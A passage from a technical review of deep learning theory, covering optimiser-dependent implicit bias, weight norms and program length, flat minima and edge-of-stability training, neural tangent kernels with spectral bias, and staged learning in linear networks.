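| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the models pre-trained with Muon and Adam each did better with their original optimiser. With LoRA, the penalty for switching optimisers shrank by 39% for the Muon model and by 78% for the Adam model.

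Switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning lowered accuracy more on some tasks than on others. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, pre-trained with Adam, solved 61.7% of school mathematics problems after full fine-tuning with Adam, but 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, the two optimisers tied at 59.6%. On commonsense questions, they were almost equal even with full fine-tuning.

Qu and colleagues suggest that Adam and Muon build different structures into the weights, and that switching between them disrupts what the model has learned. In support, they found that Muon spreads a matrix's strength over more singular directions, and that the best learning rate is lower after a switch. Their evidence for a link to the norms in the theorems is weaker. In their regression example, which has a single training input, Muon reaches the fit with the smallest spectral norm, but gradient descent reaches the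 same fit. The example therefore distinguishes Muon from Adam but not from gradient descent.

### Small weights and short programs

Many of the results above select small weights in some norm, and developers often add weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. This would favour simple functions if small weights implied a short description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved such a link for looped transformers, which apply the same block repeatedly and can use as much memory as they need. Each weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ and lie within fixed limits. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest possible value of Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ/δᵖ is then approximately

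K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the sum is the squared Euclidean norm divided by δ².

The proof requires the fixed grid of values because it makes every non-zero weight at least δ in size. A network with N non-zero weights therefore has a sum of at least N. A program that reproduces the network must list where these weights are, which takes about log₂ N bits each, or N log₂ N bits in total, so a network with few non-zero weights gives a short program. Conversely, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights almost as efficiently. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ.

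Without the grid, a small norm would not limit the number of non-zero weights, because a million weights of 0.001 have a squared norm of only 1. The looping also matters, because an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers cannot run every program.

The theorem also concerns the smallest network that computes a function, which gradient descent may not find. Musat shows that with a suitable amount of weight decay, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the best choice under a prior of 2^(−K(f)). But his preliminary analysis suggests that drawing weights from a common prior, such as a Gaussian, does not produce that prior over functions.

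Jacot proved a related result in 2025 for residual networks, using the size of a binary circuit instead of the length of a program. The result gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest weight norm needed to approximate a function, rather than an exact equivalence.

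## Step size, gradient noise and flat minima

Most results in the previous section apply to training with very small steps and gradients computed on all the data. Developers usually take much larger steps and estimate each gradient from a small batch. A popular explanation for why this helps is that it leads training to flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

### Why flat minima might generalise

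In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima generalise better because rough values of the weights are enough to describe the network, so the description needs fewer bits. PAC-Bayes bounds rely on the same reduction.

Another argument treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. Suppose the training loss near a minimum is ½Sx², where S is the curvature, and the test minimum lies 0.1 away. The shift raises the test loss at the training minimum by 0.005 if S is 1 and by 0.5 if S is 100.

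Keskar and colleagues reported supporting evidence in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). Networks trained with large batches generalised worse, by as much as 5%, and ended in sharper minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recounts that the gap seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small batches helps the weights escape from sharp minima.

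### The same function with a different sharpness

Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at a point, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that two settings of a network's weights can give the same function but differ enormously in sharpness.

Because a ReLU's output scales with its input, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number α and divide the next layer's weights by α without changing the function. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, v·max(wx, 0), and one training example, x = 1 with target 1. When w is positive, the loss is ½(vw − 1)². Every positive pair with vw = 1 fits the example exactly and has sharpness v² + w². The sharpness is 2 for w = v = 1, but about 100 for w = 10 and v = 0.1.

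Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make almost any minimum of a network with one hidden ReLU layer arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't distinguish between these minima, because that volume is infinite for every minimum in which neither layer is zero.

Raw sharpness therefore cannot explain generalisation on its own, but it could still be informative about trained networks, because training does not rescale layers arbitrarily. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for rescaling by measuring how the loss responds when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the example, each entry of the Hessian is multiplied by the sizes of the two weights involved, and the top eigenvalue is then 2 for every pair that fits.

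### The largest curvature a step size allows

On the loss ½Sx², the gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which requires S < 2/η. If S is larger, x changes sign at every step and grows. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies x by −0.8, so after ten steps about 11% of the distance remains. A step size of 0.11 multiplies x by −1.2, so after ten steps x is about six times as far from the minimum as when it started.

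With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate x, and training diverges if the curvature along even one of them is above 2/η. So we would expect successful training to stay where the sharpness is below 2/η.

### Training at the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, however, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that when they trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. They call this regime the edge of stability. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

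One run used a step size of η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, and η = 2/300 after that. With the smaller step size, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300, so the larger step size had evidently been limiting it.

Small enough steps avoid the edge but make training slower. One network needed 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. When a standard convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 along the smooth path that infinitely small steps would follow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so staying below the limit would have required a step size under 0.0009.

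Nobody knows why the sharpness rises. It rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With SGD it does not level off at a fixed value, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness in this sense affects generalisation.

### Why the loss still falls

On a quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the oscillation grows forever, but in a network the oscillation changes the curvature. A small example is the loss ½yx² − 0.01y, where y is the curvature in the x direction. The second term makes gradient descent raise y, much as training a network raises sharpness.

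1. While y is below 2/η, x shrinks towards zero and y slowly rises.
2. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. The derivative with respect to y is ½x² − 0.01. It is positive once x² exceeds 0.02, whichever side x is on, so each step now lowers y.
4. When y falls below 2/η, x shrinks and the cycle starts again.

Damian and colleagues found this feedback for general losses in 2023. If the weights are displaced by x from their average position w̄ along the sharpest direction u, the gradient is approximately

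∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is now the sharpness. The middle term cancels as x alternates in sign, but the last term does not, and it pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged over the oscillations to get a smooth path, the central flow. When one direction is at the edge, it follows

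dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S], with σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Here σ², the average of x², takes the only value that keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η (in the example, σ² = 0.02). Substituting this value removes the part of the gradient step that would raise the sharpness. The remaining part never points uphill, so the loss along the central flow cannot rise. The measured loss is higher by about σ²/η because the actual weights bounce between the walls of a valley while their average moves along the floor.

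The central flow accurately predicted the long-run path of the weights and the size of the oscillations in several architectures. Its derivation is informal, and the flow covers only full-batch training and becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) rigorously analyzes why training on one simple function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

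### Finite steps as a penalty on the gradient

Finite steps have an effect even below the edge. On the loss ½Sx², one step multiplies x by 1 − ηS, whereas following the smooth path for the same time multiplies it by e^(−ηS). To make the smooth path match the step, we have to replace S with −log(1 − ηS)/η, which is about S + ηS²/2. The loss becomes ½Sx² + (η/4)S²x². Since the gradient is Sx, gradient descent approximately follows the smooth path for

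L + (η/4)‖∇L‖².

Barrett and Dherin derived this penalty for general losses in 2020. For mini-batches, ‖∇L‖² becomes the average squared norm of the batch gradients. This equals the squared norm of the full gradient plus the variance between batches, so SGD also penalises differences between batch gradients. With the squared loss, however, every batch gradient is zero at an exact fit, so the penalty affects the path to an exact fit but does not favour one exact fit over another.

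Cohen and colleagues found that adding the penalty made the smooth path only slightly more accurate below the edge of stability and failed at the edge. In the quadratic example, each step jumps across the minimum once ηS exceeds 1. A smooth path down a modified loss cannot do this, which may explain the failure.

### Label noise and the drift to flatter points

Theorists often replace batch noise with label noise, which adds a fresh random error to the target at every step. In the example with loss ½(vw − 1)², let r be the prediction minus the noisy target. A step changes w by −ηrv and v by −ηrw, so

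w² − v² ← (1 − η²r²)(w² − v²).

Without noise, r goes to zero as the network fits the example, and the imbalance between w and v stops changing. With label noise, r keeps fluctuating, so the imbalance shrinks towards zero. Since vw stays near 1, the weights drift to w = v = 1, the flattest exact fit. If r² averages 0.25 and η is 0.1, the imbalance halves about every 280 steps. If η is 0.01 instead, halving takes 100 times as many steps.

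Several theoretical papers found that SGD with label noise implicitly minimises the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) review these papers in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. Cohen and colleagues point out that such analyses apply only in limiting cases, such as very small steps, and only once the loss is already near zero.

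Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found a smaller role for noise. SGD still learned the components of the target from strongest to weakest, but more slowly. Without label noise, each component settled at the value that noiseless training reaches, and with label noise it kept fluctuating. Their theory assumes balanced layers, which corresponds to w² = v² here, so it could not have revealed a drift towards balance.

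### Finitely many learned directions

Noise can also simplify what a wide network learns. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, studied two-layer networks of unlimited width trained by SGD with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. As the noise goes to zero, the incoming weights and constants of the hidden units line up along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups (including the division that leaves one group empty). Units along the same direction can be merged, so a finite network computes the same function. The theorem assumes that the weight distribution converges in this limit.

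For ten points in general position on a plane, P is 46 and the limit is 91 directions. No two directions activate the same set of training points in the same way. For networks with one input, Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) had already shown in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* that the learned function bends at most three times between neighbouring training points.

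The limit grows quickly with the data, reaching about 35 trillion for 100 points in ten dimensions, far more than the number of units in any real layer. Liang and colleagues accept that the limit does not give a useful guarantee of generalisation. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from noise. De Dios and Bruna showed in 2020 that exact fits minimising a norm closely related to weight decay need at most 2P units, with no noise involved. The noise does ensure that training converges to a solution the theorists can describe.

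### Can training do without noise?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD using the full gradient at every step. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and changed the procedure in stages:

| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
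| Full batch, longer with a gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also penalising batch gradients, with larger steps | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. When Geiping and colleagues replaced them with ten fixed altered copies of the dataset, full-batch training reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

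Randomness is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. About nine tenths of the original gap disappeared before an explicit version of the mini-batch penalty was added, so SGD's advantage came largely from optimising better. But the last improvement came with that penalty, which keeps part of SGD's bias without its randomness.

Noise seems to matter even less when training never repeats an example, as is common for language models. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes at the same number of training steps for two image networks and a small GPT-2. Small batches eventually gave a lower test loss when the networks saw the same data repeatedly, but large batches were consistently better when the data was always fresh.

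They also switched some runs from small to large batches partway through. The loss fell sharply and then followed the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, but shifted in time. This suggests that batch noise had slowed training without leading it to a different kind of solution. The result is only about batch noise and doesn't show what large steps do.

### Does sharpness predict generalisation?

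Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on much larger models than earlier studies had. Its correlation with test error was near zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

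They also examined models whose training settings varied more widely, and found that sharpness often tracks the learning rate. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, flatter solutions generalised better, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation. When CLIP, an image model pre-trained on a very large dataset, was fine-tuned with larger learning rates, the solutions were flatter but did worse on unusual images, probably because the larger learning rates damaged the original features. A correlation between flatness and generalisation may therefore arise because one training setting affects both.

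The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. In a simple model that predicts Σβᵢxᵢ, where each βᵢ is a product of two weights, one version of average sharpness equals Σ|βᵢ| and the corresponding worst-case version equals the largest |βᵢ|. Low average sharpness suits targets that depend on few features, while low worst-case sharpness suits targets that depend on many.

Theoretical results are similarly mixed. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found two-layer ReLU networks for which flatness provably implies generalisation, and others for which some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise. For some of these other networks, algorithms designed to minimise sharpness still found solutions that generalised, so something besides flatness must explain their success. *A Function-Centric Perspective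 on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly, and relates the difference in sharpness to the geometry of the models' decision boundaries.

### How quickly networks forget their initial weights

Step size and noise also determine how much the starting point matters. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* reports experiments on CIFAR-10 that varied the scale of a residual network's initial weights by a factor of 25. With SGD, batches of 128 and a low learning rate of 0.001, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted over 99.5% of the training data. With Adam and Muon, the spread was only about 4 to 5 points. It disappeared under a standard SGD recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, which also gave the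 best accuracy, 94.2%.

The two-weight example shows why longer training may not help. The imbalance w² − v² shrinks by a fraction η²r² per step, so with very small steps it barely changes before the network fits the data. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks it by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, even after r reaches zero. The researchers therefore measured forgetting by Ση²/b for SGD with batch size b, and by λΣη for weight decay, with the sums running over all steps:

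| SGD with batches of 128 | Measure of forgetting | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.001, 300 passes | Ση²/b ≈ 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| η = 0.001, 5,000 passes | Ση²/b ≈ 0.012 | about 26 points |
| η = 0.01, λ = 0.001 | λΣη ≈ 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| η = 0.01, λ = 0.005 | λΣη ≈ 4.7 | below 1 point |

The researchers conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training rather than from the prior over functions at initialisation. Their experiments do not fully support this. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, so multiplying most layers' weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes each SGD step about a hundredth as effective. Part of the spread may therefore reflect smaller effective steps instead of a different initial function. Also, even if training erases the effect of the initial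 weights' scale, the architecture still has an influence throughout training.

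## Very wide networks as kernel methods, and the preference for low frequencies

With a commonly used scaling of the weights, training a very wide network barely changes any single weight. The network then behaves like linear regression on features fixed by the initial weights, and we can calculate which patterns it learns first. Networks used in practice behave differently because their features change during training.

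### The neural tangent kernel

Close to the initial weights w₀, a network is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output at x changes as each weight increases. This expression is linear in the weights, though usually not in x. Training it is therefore linear regression, with the entries of ∇f(x; w₀) as the features.

A gradient step on one training example x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′). With the squared loss, the output at another input x then changes by −η times the error at x′ times

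K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave this function its name. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and here two inputs are similar if correcting the network's output on one also changes its output on the other.

The gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel normally changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers if each layer divides its sums by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. A network without a nonlinearity shows why. Let f(x) = (1/√n) Σvᵢwᵢx, with n hidden units and all weights drawn from a standard Gaussian:

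1. The kernel is (xx′/n) Σ(vᵢ² + wᵢ²). This is an average over many units, so it is close to 2xx′ for almost any draw.
2. To raise the output at x = 1 by 1, gradient descent changes each vᵢ by about wᵢ/(2√n) and each wᵢ by about vᵢ/(2√n). With 10,000 units, a typical change is 0.005.
3. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so they add up. Their effects on the kernel have random signs and mostly cancel, so the kernel changes by only about one part in 10,000.

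The theorem requires a smooth activation function, but Jacot and colleagues saw the same trend in four-layer ReLU networks. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown noticeably in a network 500 units wide and hardly at all in one 10,000 units wide.

The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. The features in this regime are therefore fixed before the data arrive, as classical theory assumes. Gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to its starting point, as it does in ordinary linear regression.

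### Large eigenvalues first

Let e be the vector of errors on the training examples, and K the matrix of kernel values between each pair of examples. With the squared loss and very small steps, e changes at the rate −ηKe, where η is the learning rate. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ therefore shrinks with training time t as exp(−ηλt).

Suppose two neighbouring inputs each have a kernel value of 0.505 with themselves and 0.495 with each other. The kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.01. The first represents what the two targets have in common and the second their difference. With η = 1, cutting the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 4.6 time units for the common part and 460 for the difference. If the targets are 1 and 0 and the network starts at zero, its predictions at time 4.6 are still about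 0.52 and 0.47.

For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first eigenvector was almost constant across the digits, so a wide network corrects its average output about 42 times as fast as it learns the next pattern. They suggest that stopping early can reduce overfitting because the patterns with small eigenvalues, which the network learns more slowly, are typically noisier.

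### Low frequencies before high ones

A slowly varying function takes similar values at neighbouring inputs, so it resembles the fast eigenvector in the example. So we would expect networks to learn low frequencies first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tested this on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. They trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on 200 evenly spaced points and tracked each frequency in its output. The network learned the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest.

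The order was the same when the highest frequency had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) attributes the preference for low frequencies to their dominance of the error early in training. That may contribute to the preference on real data, but it cannot explain this result.

Rahaman and colleagues also found that randomly perturbing the weights of a trained network degraded the high-frequency parts of its output first. Functions with strong high-frequency components therefore seem to occupy less of parameter space, which fits the earlier results on random weights.

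For a classifier, frequency means how fast the output changes as the input changes, not how much fine detail a picture contains. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) took images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged each image's label with those of similar images. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. In every network they tested, including VGG16, a standard deep image network, the error on the low-frequency part fell faster.

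Xu and colleagues attribute the preference for low frequencies to the smoothness of common activation functions. They also use this preference to explain why networks generalise badly on parity, although Paren's networks did learn a parity rule.

Functions with lower frequencies do not always generalize better. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found that changes which improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

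### Blurred images and slow solvers

The preference for low frequencies is harmful when a network has to reproduce fine detail. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to map a position in an image to the colour there, using a quarter of the pixels for training and the rest for testing. Ordinary networks produced blurred pictures because their gradients are nearly the same at neighbouring positions, so patterns that vary between neighbours have tiny eigenvalues.

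One remedy for the preference for low frequencies replaces the position v with the values cos(2πb·v) and sin(2πb·v) for many random frequencies b. With a single frequency in one dimension, the similarity of two mapped positions is cos(2πb(v − v′)). For positions 0.01 apart, the similarity falls from 0.998 when b is 1 to zero when b is 25, so at the higher frequency the network can learn to treat them differently.

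The standard measure of image quality rose from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels for photographs and from 18.4 to 30.5 for images of text, which means the squared error fell by factors of roughly 4 and 16. The frequencies need tuning because, if they are too high, the network fits the training pixels but does badly between them.

When Xu and colleagues used a network to solve Poisson's equation, which is common in physics and engineering, the network was also slow to find the high-frequency parts of the solution and found the low-frequency parts first. The Jacobi method, a conventional iterative solver, finds the high-frequency parts first. Starting with the network and switching to the Jacobi method at the right time was faster than using either alone.

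### Initial weights and sparse solutions

Large initial weights can also keep the kernel nearly fixed, because each weight needs only a small relative change to alter the output. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues worked out this effect exactly for a simple diagonal network in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020). The network predicts Σβᵢxᵢ, with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All the weights start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero.

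During training, βᵢ changes at a rate proportional to (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) times the usual gradient. If α is large, uᵢ² + vᵢ² hardly changes, and the coefficients approach the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. If α is small, a coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, and training approaches the exact fit with the smallest Σ|βᵢ|, in which many coefficients are often zero.

For any α, very small steps lead to the exact fit that minimises

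Σ α²q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When z is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. When z is large, it grows almost in proportion to |z|. For the earlier regression example, x = (1, 2) with target 10, the formula gives:

| Initial weight α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 4.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 4.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.99 |

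All four solutions fit the example, but the last nearly ignores the first feature.

Width matters too. When Woodworth and colleagues showed a two-layer matrix factorisation 60 random entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one, small initial weights recovered the missing entries. In the kernel regime, the missing entries stayed at their initial values. The change occurred where α² times the width was about 1, so a wider model needs smaller initial weights to leave the kernel regime. The cost of very small weights is a slow start to training. (They also make learning proceed in steps, which the next section covers.)

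### When fixed features need far more data

Woodworth and colleagues note that when only r of d independent features affect the target, the sparse solution needs a number of examples proportional to r log d, while the diagonal network's kernel solution needs a number proportional to d. With r = 10 and d = 10,000, r log d is about 92.

This compares the network only with its own kernel, but a short argument extends the gap to every fixed kernel when the target is a single unknown feature. Take independent features with mean 0 and variance 1:

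1. A kernel method trained on n examples predicts a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ). The labels affect the weights in this sum but not the functions.
2. These functions span at most n dimensions, while the d possible targets point in d perpendicular directions.
3. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared error is therefore at least 1 − n/d of the target's variance.

With 10,000 features and 1,000 examples, any fixed kernel misses at least 90% of the variance on average. The number of examples needed to find the sparse solution grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This advantage depends on the target being sparse in these particular features, so a small starting scale would help less if every feature mattered.

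### Feature learning at infinite width

The kernel regime results from how the weights and learning rate scale with width, and other scalings avoid it. Suppose we divide the output of the earlier linear network by n instead of √n and multiply the learning rate by n. Each unit now contributes so little that its weights must change by an amount comparable to their own size before the output changes noticeably, so the hidden features keep changing however wide the network is. *On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (2023) defines feature learning as a change in the values of the hidden units that does not vanish as width grows.

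Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of such scalings. They proved that if a scaling is stable and lets the function change during training, its infinite-width limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The usual scaling gives a kernel limit because its learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/width to keep training stable. Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), lets every layer change as much as possible without the outputs diverging. These results apply when the number of training steps does not grow with width.

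They tested the limits on Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states stayed essentially random. With the new scaling, they separated into cities and states as the networks grew wider. The infinite-width feature-learning network outperformed both the kernel and finite networks on word analogies and on learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples.

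### How far practical networks depart from the kernel

Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST from initial weights of different sizes. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, but test error was about 1.4% with initial weights up to twice the standard size and about 2.4% with initial weights at least 50 times the standard size. Training only the output layer, which keeps the hidden features fixed, gave a test error of 2.7%. The standard size was just outside the kernel regime.

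The gap between a network and its kernel can also widen with more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) found realistic tasks on which the network's error fell with a larger power-law exponent in the number of examples, n, than the kernel's did. For example, halving an error that falls as n^(−0.5) takes four times as much data, while halving one that falls as n^(−0.25) takes 16 times as much. Taking the kernel from a network already trained on a fixed number of examples did not close the gap. The kernel also kept changing through most of training, so we can't just assume that the features settle after the first few passes.

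### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that a kernel describes even these networks. A kernel machine predicts ΣaᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes that people usually choose K by hand beforehand. Domingos's derivation works at any width:

1. With very small steps, training example i pushes the weights along −L′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the derivative of its loss with respect to the output.
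2. The output at x therefore changes at the rate −ΣL′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at the current weights.
3. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ∫L′ᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ)dt, where f₀ is the initial function.

The path kernel is the integral of Kₜ over training, and the coefficient aᵢ is an average of −L′ᵢ weighted by Kₜ. Domingos concludes that the result casts doubt on the view that deep learning discovers new representations, because the network predicts with the gradients of a predefined function.

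The formula is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. The architecture determines the expression for the gradients, but their values also depend on the labels, so the path kernel can't be written down before training. For example, the model f(x) = w²x has the tangent kernel 4w²xx′. If w starts at 0.01 and the model trains on x = 1 with target 1, the kernel value at x = x′ = 1 rises from 0.0004 to 4. With target 4, it rises to 16.

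The coefficients also depend on x, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same coefficients for every input. If the coefficients can change with x, the sum can equal any function wherever at least one K(x, xᵢ) is nonzero. Domingos offers another version in which every coefficient is −1, but its kernel includes the loss derivatives and therefore depends on the labels.

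The limits of fixed kernels therefore don't carry over to path kernels. Domingos's formula holds for the diagonal network when it is trained with very small steps, yet if its initial weights are small, the network can learn a sparse target from far fewer examples than any fixed kernel needs.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extended the formula to SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam and RMSprop. The extended version describes the expected output after training with finite steps, up to an error of order η. Momentum carries past gradients forward with decaying weights, and Adam and RMSprop rescale the directions that the kernel compares. The proofs assume smooth networks, which excludes ReLUs.

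Guo and colleagues interpret training as storing examples in a changing set of features and prediction as retrieving them by similarity. In their experiments on simple tasks, the kernel came to group inputs by class, and its agreement with the labels tracked training progress. This change in the kernel is feature learning. The formula can show how each training example contributed to a prediction only once the path of the weights during training is known, so predicting what a new network will learn requires a separate theory of that path.

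## Learning in stages and delayed generalisation

Theorists can calculate the whole path of training for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their layers. These networks learn in stages, separated by periods when the loss hardly changes. Many nonlinear networks also learn in stages. On some tasks, a network fits its training data long before it generalises.

### One component at a time

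Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, split the target matrix into its independent components. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and two layers of weights that start out balanced and lined up with the components. A component of strength s then follows the equation from the earlier matrix factorisation example,

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

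where a is the strength learned so far and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Starting from a₀, the component reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) log((s − a₀)/a₀). With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, that is 1.04 for a component of strength 4 and 3.45 for one of strength 1:

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned of strength 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
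| Learned of strength 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Loss, ½Σ(s − a)² | 8.5 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The loss stalls around time 1.5 because the weights are close to a saddle point, where the network has learned the strong component and both weights for the weak component are near zero. The gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the other weight, so both gradients are also near zero. The loss can still fall, but only if the two weights grow together.

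Smaller initial weights make the steps sharper. Making a₀ 1,000 times smaller delays the strong component by 0.86 time units and the weak one by 3.45, but each still takes the same time to grow from 10% to 90% of its strength. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1/(initial scale), then moves to the next in a fixed time.

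The exact solution requires a special starting point, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also closely described linear networks started from small random weights. Their data came from a branching tree, so the strongest components were the broadest distinctions between items, and the network learned those first. A tanh network behaved similarly on this task, though they caution that this probably depends on the problem. Corlouer and colleagues found that with SGD, the noise along a component peaks shortly before the network has fully learned it, so the noise carries information about the stage of learning.

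### Saddles in other architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extended this picture to ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They count a function as simple if a network needs only a few units to express it, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head (a part of a transformer that determines which tokens to combine).

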